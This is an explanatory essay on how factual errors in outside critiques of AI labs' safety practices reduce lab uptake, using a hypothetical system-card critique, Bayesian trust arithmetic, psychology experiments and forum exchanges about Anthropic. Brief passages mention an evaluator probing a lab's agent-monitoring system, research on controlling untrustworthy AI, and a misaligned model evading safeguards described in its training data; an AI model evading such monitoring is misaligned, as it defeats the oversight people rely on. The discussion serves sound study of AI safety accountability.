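# How factual errors in outside safety critiques affect whether AI labs act on them

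## What is an outside safety critique, and how can a lab take it up?

AI labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models. A lab tests its own models for dangerous abilities, writes its own policy on what to do about them, and largely decides how much of this the public can read. An outside critique is a public claim, by someone the lab does not employ, that the lab's safety conduct or safety evidence falls short. It can be a newspaper investigation, a letter grade, or a blog post complaining that a report came out late.

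Outside safety critiques draw much of their material from two kinds of document that labs publish. A safety framework is a lab's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches given thresholds. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A system card, or model card, accompanies a model's release and describes the model's risks and the tests the lab ran on it.

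Uptake means any effect a critique has in the lab, whether somebody reads it, the company answers it, or a document, policy or product changes. Outside critics work with partial information and sometimes get facts wrong. It is hard to say how much these errors reduce uptake, because the lab's incentives, its staff's spare time, public pressure and the critic's standing also affect how the lab responds.

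### The critics and what they can see

Journalists can learn things that no company has published, because staff talk to them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades for AI companies, relied on investigative reporting for practices the companies had not disclosed. However, staff may speak only anonymously. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described a study that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. The study drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of four leading labs, and quoted some employees' worries without naming the person or the company. Many of these employees expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. But when the company is unnamed, a manager who reads that a lab has weak containment can assume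 that it is a different lab.

Former staff know how a lab worked internally when they left, but that knowledge becomes outdated. Contracts may also prevent them from speaking out. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company.

Academics can test publicly available products and read documents closely, but they need the lab's permission for anything deeper. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

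Scorecard authors rate several companies against the same criteria, relying mostly on published text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25 per cent on sharing information with peers and governments, because its framework did not specify what it would share and when. That may be a fair grade for the document, but it does not measure how much the company shares in practice.

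Campaigners, who press for laws or a halt to development, tend to build on other critics' findings, but the categories overlap. The Future of Life Institute both grades companies and advocates for policies, and one of its grading indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

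Evaluators are specialist organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them get only the access an ordinary user has. They can measure what a model does when they prompt it, but they see little of how the company supervises its own use of the model. A few have recently had more access. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A third-party audit is an assessment by an independent body that has information or access the public lacks, and such audits are still uncommon.

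### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all of these people know less about the company's conduct than the company does, and the company chooses what to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders can rarely learn from public information the precise conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

The gap may be widening. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. The 2025 index used different indicators and added new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data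 overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap inflates scores because the model has already seen the questions.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A lab that published its detailed thinking on how a model might help someone build a chemical weapon would help people who want to build one, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. But whether or not the secrecy is justified, outside critics have to guess at what the lab withholds.

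The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to guess at some of what companies do. Its staff find it hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. They cannot see what a company spends on protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they look at how it assesses cybersecurity risks instead. They also cannot verify what companies tell them, so they have to assume that official reports are truthful.

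Outside critics can therefore be too harsh or too generous. A critic who assumes a lab didn't do any work it didn't report will accuse it of skipping work it did, while one who believes everything in a system card will miss work the lab did badly. Companies have a reason to complain about false accusations but none to point out undeserved credit, so false accusations are probably overrepresented among the mistakes that become public.

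### One critique taken apart

Suppose that a lab called Northlight releases a model called Vega, and a critic writes:

> Northlight published Vega's system card three weeks after the release, and the card is only 40 pages long. The company never tested whether Vega could help someone build a biological weapon. It skipped the test to get ahead of a rival. Releasing the model in that state was irresponsible.

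Suppose also that the card did come out three weeks late, that it has 46 pages, and that Northlight ran the weapons test before release but left the result out of the card.

A factual claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. The timing, the page count and the missing test are all factual claims, and only the timing is right. "Irresponsible" is a normative claim, a statement about what ought to be done or what deserves blame. The facts bear on it, but no test log can settle it. The remark about the rival is a motive claim, a statement about why a person or company acted. It is presumably either true or false, but the critic inferred the motive without being present for the decision.

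The wrong page count is a peripheral error, because the conclusion still stands when the count is corrected to 46. The claim that the test was missing is a central error. "In that state" means untested, so the verdict no longer follows once Northlight shows that it ran the test. The claim about why Northlight skipped the test also fails, because Northlight didn't skip it.

Whether an error is central depends on the critique's conclusion. If the critic had concluded only that customers spent three weeks without a safety report, the mistake about the test would have been peripheral and the complaint would have been sound. The critic could also have written, accurately, that the card contains no result for a biological weapons test. Instead, the critic damaged the critique with one inference that went beyond what anyone outside the lab could see.

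### From noticing to acting

Five things can happen to the Vega critique at Northlight: someone notices it, someone checks it, the company answers it, staff argue over it, and someone acts on it. The order varies, and some may not happen. A press office may answer before any engineer has checked the critique, and a team may fix the problem without anyone answering.

Some of the fullest public accounts of how labs work internally come from two researchers at Google DeepMind. They describe large labs from within one company, and by outsiders they mostly mean people who want a lab to adopt a safety technique, so their remarks apply only loosely to accusations.

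When a critique arrives by email, the person who opens it decides whether it gets any attention. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he looks at a cold email briefly and will quite possibly reply if he can do so within a minute. He holds anything that takes longer to a high standard, so a sound critique can fail at this stage because it is 3,000 words long. He advises people to write to junior staff, who have more time and can pass a promising message up. Press coverage avoids the problem because executives will hear about a newspaper story even if a researcher would have ignored the email.

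The people who know the work, usually the safety team, check a critique's claims. At Northlight, they could find the weapons test in minutes. Harder claims take days to check, and someone has to decide that the check is worth the time. Nanda advises outsiders to do work convincing enough that a lab's safety team will want to flesh out the evidence itself. A check can end early because nobody has time, or because the checker finds an error and stops trusting the rest of the critique.

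Communications staff, lawyers and executives, rather than the checker, probably decide whether to answer in public. They may prefer silence even when the checker has found that the critic is right, because an admission carries legal and reputational risk. Some critics make answering easier by offering a right of reply, which lets the criticised party see and answer claims before or alongside publication. The transparency index, an academic project, did this in 2023 by sending companies their scores to rebut. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey. Five leading companies answered it for the first time in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). In summer 2026, five of nine answered, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

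An answer can also concede nothing. When OpenAI whistleblowers published an open letter in 2024, a spokeswoman agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and promised continued engagement with governments and civil society, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

If the critique gets further, people inside the lab may disagree about it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that different people in a large company protect different interests, and that an important dispute goes to increasingly senior staff until it reaches someone who can settle it. A safety team can therefore agree with a critic and still be overruled. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Who has the final say may also be unclear from outside. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment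 independently of the executives.

How hard it is for a lab to act on a critique depends on whether it has to change a document, a policy or a model. A lab can correct a sentence in a system card in an afternoon. A change to a safety framework needs senior approval. Changing the model itself is the hardest, judging by what Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in December 2025. One set of weights has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to languages, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with other requirements in ways nobody predicted. Filters that sit outside the model are easier to adjust. Shah said a lab can do only a few things for safety at a time, so outsiders should treat it as apathetic and spell out exactly what to do and why it will not hurt anything else.

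Shah is describing his own employer, and "too busy" is a more flattering explanation than "unwilling". It also fits some critiques better than others. A lab can publish a system card on time without changing the model's weights, so engineering constraints do little to explain why it would ignore a complaint about a late one.

### How anyone would know

No published study seems to measure directly how labs take up outside safety critiques. The available evidence is staff testimony, case histories and experiments from other settings.

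Companies rarely credit critics. Brundage and colleagues found that labs sometimes leave even the evaluators they work with unnamed in their system cards, so an uninvited critic is unlikely to be credited. Changes also have several causes. By July 2026 five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which scorecard authors had wanted, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching. A company's silence is hard to interpret too. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Perrigo asked about the Gladstone findings, but they may have agreed with the findings, dismissed them or needed more time to reply.

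A dated change by a lab is evidence that it took up a critique, and the evidence is stronger when the change matches a specific request and follows soon after. Wan and colleagues report that, for the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and some set up internal processes to take part. The researchers had asked for these disclosures directly, which makes the cause unusually clear. Scores were lower a year later, which suggests that uptake can fade.

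A lab's acknowledgement that a critique prompted a change is even better evidence, though few acknowledgements are unambiguous. OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language from its staff agreements, and Platformer noted that this came after Vox had reported on them. The timing makes it very plausible that the reporting prompted the change, but Platformer's journalist, rather than OpenAI, drew that link.

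Staff testimony can reveal outside influence that left no public trace. Asked which outside research had helped most, Shah named work by Redwood Research, a nonprofit, on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy. He told Wiblin that Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems, and that Redwood contributed a way to evaluate how well the monitoring works. This is evidence that the lab took up an outside method, but it is weaker evidence of how the same people treat an accusation. Staff are also more likely to remember outsiders they respect.

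The clearest evidence of labs acting on outside critiques involves testers they gave access to. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Even for invited assessors, there is little consensus on how results should be "disclosed and acted upon", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Charnock and colleagues propose that each lab make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing assessors' findings, take unresolved concerns to the board, and publish which recommendations it will adopt, with later progress reports. This would publicly show how labs respond to assessors working inside the company, but journalists and academics would still depend on what the company chose to mention.

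## Why can one factual error sink a critique?

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies, published a long essay arguing that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI development while presenting themselves as the cautious ones. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, replied in a personal capacity on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He thought that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that the journalist Karen Hao and the campaigner Max Tegmark were unreliable sources on Anthropic. He regretted not having the time or energy to reply in more detail.

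Lab employees rarely explain in public why they won't engage with a critique, so this testimony is useful. The other evidence on the effects of errors comes from a few similar exchanges, some arithmetic about trust, and psychology experiments on students and other volunteers.

### One essay, two replies

Errors were only one of Hatfield-Dodds's reasons. He also disagreed with Ellen about whether Anthropic had published any important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. He found the essay one-sided and uncharitable, and he said his own views rested partly on information that wasn't public. He would probably have rejected the essay's conclusion even if every fact in it had been right, but the errors may have kept Ellen from getting a detailed answer.

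Ellen had worked mostly from public information. He admitted in his essay that it was not a balanced analysis and asked people with inside knowledge to point out misreadings. After Hatfield-Dodds replied, Ellen said he could imagine that some of his claims were simply wrong, and asked again for corrections. Hatfield-Dodds's first reply didn't list any errors, so readers of the exchange can't tell how many the essay contained or whether any was central.

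Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, responded differently to the same essay. He first corrected Ellen's claim that Sam Bankman-Fried was among the initial investors, noting that Bankman-Fried's company FTX bought its $500 million of non-voting shares later. He then addressed a complaint he often hears, that someone who worries about AI shouldn't invest in it. He accepted that this was fair if one asks what happens when every investor like him follows the same policy, but he still thought Anthropic's founders would have had no trouble raising the money elsewhere. He upvoted the essay, and Ellen fixed the mistake.

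Later in the conversation, Ellen criticized Tallinn's published funding priorities as too soft on AI companies. Tallinn agreed that the page was out of date and forwarded the criticism to the people drafting a new version. This is an example of a funder, not a lab, acting on criticism.

The same essay got a refusal from Hatfield-Dodds and a concession from Tallinn. Tallinn needed only a sentence to correct a peripheral error about a deal he knew personally. Hatfield-Dodds believed the essay had many errors, and correcting them all would have taken hours. Tallinn also doesn't work for the company, so he was freer to concede a point. Two people are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

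A disputed claim can even attract a reply. In the same thread, another commenter wrote that Anthropic's leadership had strong control over appointments to its board, which a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is supposed to prevent. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim "simply false", because the trust's shares entitle it to appoint a majority of the board. The commenter answered that they had meant influence in practice, which leadership could have even if the trust holds the formal power. During this exchange, Hatfield-Dodds also explained that the trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it. He gave more information in response to this short claim, which he could correct from memory, than he had in response to a long essay.

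It also used up his patience. Hatfield-Dodds mentioned Anthropic's certificate of incorporation but declined to link to it, because other people in earlier discussions had misunderstood basic points such as who held which kind of shares. He complained that almost nobody in these discussions understood how corporate boards normally work, and then left the thread.

### Why a busy reader stops

Rohin Shah's advice to model a lab as apathetic suggests that a factual error is dangerous because busy readers will take the first decent reason to stop reading, even if they aren't looking for mistakes. Many people who worry about AI instead see themselves as adversaries of the labs. If they are right, an error is dangerous because the company will read every line looking for one.

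Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies do care about safety, and that Google DeepMind spends money on a safety team it didn't need to have. But a lab with room for only a few safety improvements has to choose among good ideas from inside and outside, so it may not act on a critique even if nobody there dislikes it.

Factual errors can also make a critic's recommendation bad. Shah thinks that choosing the right action in AI requires knowing many facts, and his example shows how quickly those facts change. Two or three years before the interview, some researchers wanted developers to add papers and blog posts about AI alignment to a model's training data, hoping this would make the model better at alignment research. According to Shah, opinion has since nearly reversed, because such text may teach a model to act like a malicious AI and may describe the safeguards that a misaligned model would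 need to evade. A critic who faulted a lab today for leaving this material out would be asking for something that many safety researchers consider harmful. Staff who noticed the outdated premise would have good reason to doubt the rest of the critic's advice.

However, even an accurate critique may get little attention. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about their views on risk, including what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled that, with a single exception, everyone named an advance in what AI could do, such as GPT-4, so apparently hardly anyone named an argument from inside or outside the lab. The question was about the importance of safety in general, so a well-documented complaint about a late system card might still get the card published. But the answers suggest that critics' arguments usually do less than advances in AI to change a researcher's whole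 outlook.

When time is short, a small loss of trust can keep a critique from being checked at all. Suppose a safety researcher has one free afternoon and two critiques that would each take an afternoon to check. She has found a mistake in one. If the critiques are otherwise alike, she will check the other, even if she thinks the flawed one is only slightly less likely to be right.

### How far should one error lower trust?

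Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough idea of how far trust should fall after a factual error. Suppose every critic is either careful, getting 95 per cent of factual claims right, or careless, getting 60 per cent right. Lab staff don't know which kind wrote the critique and consider both equally likely. Before they check anything, the chance that any given claim is true is the average of the two figures, 77.5 per cent.

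Now someone picks a claim at random, checks it and finds that it is wrong. A careful critic gets a claim wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a careless one 40 per cent of the time. The chance that this critic is careful is therefore

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.025 / 0.225 ≈ 11 per cent.

The chance that another of the critic's claims is true becomes 0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.60, or about 64 per cent. The error has cut the chance that the critic is careful from one in two to one in nine, but it has lowered the chance that the next claim is true by less than 14 percentage points.

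Staff who feel accused will probably look for a mistake rather than check a claim at random. If they search ten claims and announce only that at least one is wrong, that is weaker evidence of carelessness than an error in a claim picked at random, because even a careful critic has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But a careless critic is almost certain to make one, so the chance that the critic is careful still falls to 29 per cent, and the chance that an eleventh claim is true falls to 70 per cent.

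If the staff also announce that the other nine claims were right, the result reverses. A careful critic makes exactly one mistake in ten claims about 32 per cent of the time, and a careless critic only 4 per cent of the time. One error in ten is therefore good evidence that the critic is careful, which makes an eleventh claim more believable than it was before anyone checked.

| What staff report | Chance the critic is careful | Chance an unchecked claim is true |
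|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 77.5% |
| One claim, picked at random, is wrong | 11% | 64% |
| At least one of ten claims is wrong | 29% | 70% |
| Exactly one of ten claims is wrong | 89% | 91% |

The last two rows can describe the same critique and the same mistake. When a company says only that a report "contains errors", readers can't tell which row applies. They should ask how many claims the company checked.

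The percentages are invented, and the size of the drop depends on them. If careless critics got 85 per cent of their claims right instead of 60, a random error would lower the chance of the next claim being true only from 90 per cent to 87.5. The calculation also assumes that each claim is right or wrong independently once we know what kind of critic made it. In practice, errors cluster, and ten claims taken from one unreliable book may all be wrong. If Hatfield-Dodds is right about Hao and Tegmark, his objection would therefore be more damaging than a correction to any single sentence, because it would cast doubt on everything in the essay that depended on either of them.

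None of these figures matters much for a claim that staff can check directly. In the invented Vega critique, staff may trust the critic less once they discover that the claim about a weapons test is false. But they can still confirm that the system card is three weeks late, because both dates are on Northlight's own website. Suppose that a check gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, and that it confirms the delay. The critic's track record then makes almost no difference, because a claim that started out 77.5 per cent likely to be true is now 99.7 per cent likely, and one that started at 64 per cent is now 99.4 per cent likely.

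Lab staff hold the records, so they have less need than anyone else to judge a critique by its author. An error should hurt a critique most where even they can't check its claims, as with an anonymous employee's account of a private conversation or a guess about an executive's motive. But checking takes time, and the critic's track record still affects whether anybody thinks a claim is worth an afternoon. If nobody checks the claim, it stays at 64 per cent.

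### Being wrong and certain

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about the mistaken testimony than when they had been unsure of it.

In a second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other with uncertainty. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible. These errors were peripheral to the accident, but they were enough to change which account people believed.

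Both witnesses had made a mistake, so accuracy alone can't explain why they swapped places. The researchers attribute the change to calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches what they know. A witness who was certain and wrong has shown that their certainty is unreliable, including their certainty about the accident, while one who was unsure and wrong has shown some awareness of the limits of their memory. The team warned people who overstate their confidence that "the thirteenth stroke of the clock will cast the other twelve in doubt", as quoted in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

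It is reasonable to trust a critic less after one factual error, especially if the critic stated it as certain. Suppose a critic is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful critics are right about 99 per cent of the claims they state flatly and 70 per cent of those they mark as guesses, while careless critics are right 60 per cent of the time either way. If a guess turns out to be wrong, the chance that the critic is careful drops from 50 to 43 per cent. If a flat statement turns out to be wrong, it drops to 2 per cent. "The company never tested whether Vega could help someone build a biological weapon" is a flat statement about something the critic couldn't see. If the critic had written that there was probably no test, because the system card didn't mention one, the same mistake would have damaged their credibility much less.

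In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on whether the witness had been justified in believing what they said, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choice. For example, a witness might confidently identify someone as a passenger when the passenger was actually that person's identical twin. Most people would have made the same mistake, so it is no reason to doubt the rest of the testimony.

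Outside critics make mistakes of this kind when a lab's own documents mislead them. Northlight left its test result out of the card, so it is partly to blame for the critic's error. A lab can also leave other people's errors uncorrected. In the argument about Anthropic's board, the commenter had cited a *Time* article that described the trust's influence as limited. Hatfield-Dodds said the article was materially wrong about several things. The commenter, who had already doubted that part of the article, replied that Anthropic had apparently sought the coverage and never corrected the mistake, which had been convenient for the company at the time. Critics who repeat an error like this are partly excused, but only if readers can see where it came from.

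These experiments may not apply well to labs. The 2007 participants were college students, as Tenney and colleagues noted, and the follow-up came from members of the same team, so it isn't an independent replication. The bigger problem is that people who play jurors have to reach a view using the testimony they are given, while a lab engineer can ignore a critique or check the test log to see who is right. The findings probably apply best to journalists, politicians and members of the public, who can't check much for themselves, and worst to engineers. Executives are somewhere in between, because they often rely on a colleague's summary, which is likely to mention that the author got the testing wrong.

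The source of the correction also differs. Participants learned of the witnesses' mistakes from researchers who had no stake in the verdict. When a lab points out a critic's mistake, listeners may discount the correction because the lab is the accused party. Inside the lab, though, the correction comes from a trusted colleague.

### How a weak critique can harm the next one

Some writers in the AI safety and effective altruism communities worry about "idea inoculation". Someone hears a badly argued version of an idea, decides it is nonsense, and later dismisses better versions because they sound similar. The name comes from vaccines, which use a weakened form of a disease to prepare the body for the real one.

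The psychologist William McGuire studied something like this in the early 1960s. He chose beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Some participants read arguments supporting the belief, while others read weak attacks on it with rebuttals. When participants later faced a stronger attack, those who had read the rebuttals resisted it better.

McGuire wrote the rebuttals himself, but lab staff write their own, and a factual error makes a rebuttal easy to write. Once Northlight's staff have shown that they did run the weapons test, they have a ready answer for the next person who complains about testing. That person may be saying that the test was too easy or that Northlight ignored the result, but a tired reader sees "Vega" and "biological weapons" and remembers that the company dealt with this last month.

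People who receive a lot of poor criticism also say they begin to lump their critics together and expect nothing useful from any of them. Their own position starts to feel more virtuous to them because the people attacking it are so obviously wrong. They report that this gets worse when they are stressed, when they have recently taken a lot of criticism, or when the thing under attack is in a precarious state. All of these conditions seem likely at a lab in the week of a major release. But these are self-reports, mostly from people outside the labs, and no experiment appears to have tested the effect on lab staff.

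Some of this wariness is reasonable. If a second critic copied a claim from the first, the claim is no more reliable for having appeared twice. But a critic who worked independently deserves to start again at 77.5 per cent, and inoculation would prevent that. Inoculation also means that some of the consequences of careless critics' mistakes fall on whoever writes next, like the commenters who didn't get a link to Anthropic's certificate because other people had misread it.

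### Critics from outside the group

Outsiders may get a worse hearing than insiders even before they make a mistake. In three experiments, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002, *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*) found that people were less defensive about criticism of their group when it came from another member than when it came from an outsider. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. It appears even when the wording is identical, and *Moderators of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, a thesis from Singapore, describes it as well established.

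In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani varied how much experience of Australia a foreign critic had. In two experiments, Australians were more defensive towards foreigners than towards fellow Australians, however much experience the foreigner had. Critics who had lived and worked in the country for several years met as much defensiveness as critics who had never been there, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004). The difference therefore doesn't seem to come from outsiders knowing less, and Hornsey thought suspicion about the critic's motives was responsible.

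Bystanders react similarly. When British participants read criticism of Australians, they too responded better if the critic was Australian, and again the critic's perceived motives explained the difference better than their experience did. Wounded pride can't fully explain this, because nobody had criticised the British. People seem to assume that insiders criticise their group to improve it, while outsiders may just want to hurt it.

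Expertise might therefore do little to help outside critics of AI labs. A critic could read every system card a lab has published and still come across as hostile. The Vega critique's claim that Northlight skipped the test to beat a rival would make this worse, because it implies that the critic already thinks badly of the company. Staff can then interpret an honest mistake about the test as a smear.

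Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, found that people rejected outsiders' criticism whether it was argued well or badly. If lab staff behave the same way, more fact-checking would not win them over. An error would also do little harm, because they would have dismissed the critique anyway and the error would only give them a better reason.

That doesn't fit easily with the witness experiments, in which errors mattered a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the mock jurors had no stake in either witness. They wanted to know what had happened, so they paid attention to signs of reliability. People whose own group is under attack may care more about who is attacking. A lab has both kinds of reader. The team that wrote Vega's system card has been accused of negligence, while an engineer on another product may just be curious whether the accusation is true.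 If this is right, accuracy matters most to the least defensive readers, who may also be the most likely to support the critic inside the company.

Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, criticised the classic studies of insiders and outsiders for relying on what people said when nothing was at stake, and said most were too small to give reliable results. They also suggested that the effect partly reflects general norms about who may criticise whom, which would explain the British bystanders' reactions. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) did reproduce the basic finding in a new setting, among African American, European American and Latinx American university students.

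A job is also very different from nationality or race, because a lab's employees chose the company and can leave. They could be less defensive, because an attack on an employer is less personal than an attack on one's country. They could also be more defensive, because the critic is questioning a decision they made themselves and may be paid very well to stand by. Hatfield-Dodds said he joined Anthropic because he thought it was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and that he would leave if he stopped believing this, so for him Ellen's essay amounted to an argument that he should quit.

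It isn't always clear who counts as an outsider. Lab safety researchers and their critics often read the same forums, know the same people and share fears about AI. A critic from that community might count as an insider on whether AI is dangerous but an outsider on whether Anthropic is behaving well. Shared membership doesn't guarantee a friendlier reception. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that a loud minority made the community around AI safety the most hostile and least charitable environment he spent any time in.

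### An error as a reason not to answer

Staff have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to a critic's mistakes. Hatfield-Dodds guessed that most of his colleagues avoid public argument because it is exhausting and they risk being quoted out of context. He wrote that people treat an employee who misremembers something as a liar, and that the employee probably can't publish a correction. If he is right, factual errors can hurt both sides, since a critic may lose a reader over one and an employee may embarrass their employer.

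A factual error makes it easier for a lab to dismiss a critique. An employee who writes "I don't have time for this" sounds evasive, while one who writes "this is full of errors and I don't have time to correct them" sounds reasonable. Both statements may be true, but a company that wants to avoid a question can use the second as an excuse. Outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether the errors put the employee off or the employee was never going to answer.

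The two sides may not agree on who made the mistake. When Hatfield-Dodds complained that people treat Anthropic's employees as liars, another forum user asked for examples. Someone cited the widespread belief that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and said that the company had never made this commitment and that critics had misinterpreted its statements. Others pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, and the writer Gwern had each come away from private conversations with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that this was its policy. People still disagreed about whether Amodei had made a commitment or only described a plan, and therefore about whether the critics were wrong.

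Even an employee who has given up on public argument may still consider outside suggestions. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version, and critics accused it of abandoning commitments. Hatfield-Dodds defended the change and again doubted that public engagement was a good use of his time. But he said he would read concrete suggestions for improving the new policy and argue inside the company for any he agreed with.

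## How can a critique keep its facts apart from its judgements?

On 28 November 2025, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic would be untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He wanted Anthropic's employees to demand answers from their leaders and to consider stopping work that makes models more capable. Some readers agreed that the company had behaved badly but disliked the post because they couldn't tell which statements Samin had evidence for and which he had inferred.

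Few of the people who replied said they worked at Anthropic, so the exchange is better evidence of how interested readers handle a mixture of claims than of how a lab handles one.

### The claims in Samin's post

Samin's post contains dozens of claims, and readers would have to check them in different ways.

| Kind of claim | Example from the post | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, documented | A New York AI bill covered only models trained with over $100 million of computing | Read the bill |
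| Factual, from unnamed sources | Anthropic's representatives privately opposed European rules that would have made safety frameworks compulsory | Find someone who was at the meetings |
| Factual, inferred | Anthropic is about as focused on selling products as OpenAI | Compare internal records from both companies |
| Motive | Anthropic behaves somewhat better than its rivals only because it has to look good to its own staff | Look for internal discussions of the decisions, which may not exist |
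| Normative | Anthropic is untrustworthy | Agree on a standard, then compare the company with it |

The documented claims are the easiest to use. Samin quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the US Senate in 2023 that the law should require testing and auditing of AI models. He also quoted a later article in which Amodei wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency, and passages that Anthropic had dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers can look up these passages and decide for themselves whether Amodei contradicted himself or changed his mind.

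To protect his sources, Samin didn't identify them for most of the claims that nobody had reported before, though he said he had seen supporting documents in some cases. One claim from an unnamed source was that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had pushed Congressman Jay Obernolte in December 2024 for a federal law overriding state AI laws. A commenter replied that this was impossible to evaluate without more context. Obernolte might already have been planning such a law, and Clark might only have been discussing it with him, so even a reader who trusted Samin's source wouldn't know what Clark had done.

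Samin did mark some of his guesses. He said he was speculating when he claimed that Anthropic had supported certain US export rules to keep Saudi money away from OpenAI. And because the agreement that would settle the question isn't public, he wrote only that the directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust *might* be unable to dismiss the chief executive. But marking some guesses makes the unmarked ones more misleading, since readers will assume he knows the rest to be true.

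### A smaller set of claims

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most detailed objection. He agreed that someone should collect the evidence of Anthropic's "shady" behaviour, but he advised readers to treat the post as a set of links and mostly ignore Samin's interpretation. When Samin asked which parts were unfair, Ngo first answered that the problem ran through the entire post. Pressed further, he listed six statements, including that Clark "would have known" that something he had said about the New York bill was false, and that Anthropic's mission isn't really compatible with pausing AI development. Ngo couldn't tell whether Samin had evidence for these statements or just found them plausible.

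Ngo would have preferred Samin's critique to make fewer claims, each with solid evidence, and to leave the inferences until afterwards. He thought this would do more to create common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. An employee who privately suspects that Anthropic broke a rule may say nothing, but one who knows that the whole team has seen the same proof can bring it up in a meeting without arguing the case from the beginning. The claim "Anthropic is untrustworthy" can't become common knowledge in this way, because readers will disagree about what it means. Ngo wanted to know whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general or with some other standard.

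Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with people Samin had criticised elsewhere. He also speculated about why Samin wrote such critiques, and wondered whether being Russian had something to do with it. Samin objected, and another reader complained that the discussion had turned into psychoanalysis when the best part of the post was its facts. Ngo presented his theory as a guess, but it still drew attention away from Anthropic.

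Samin replied that a conclusion can be blunt and still accurate, and that "untrustworthy" may fairly describe a company as a whole even though it has many parts. He asked people to dispute specific facts and inferences, and promised to correct any errors. He went beyond the facts because an employee who has heard a good explanation for every incident may never ask how likely it is that so many incidents would need explaining.

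Several incidents that are each weak evidence can be strong evidence together. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic's leaders are equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that each of five incidents is independently twice as likely if they are untrustworthy. One incident raises the probability that they are untrustworthy from 50 to 67 per cent. All five raise it to 97 per cent, or odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

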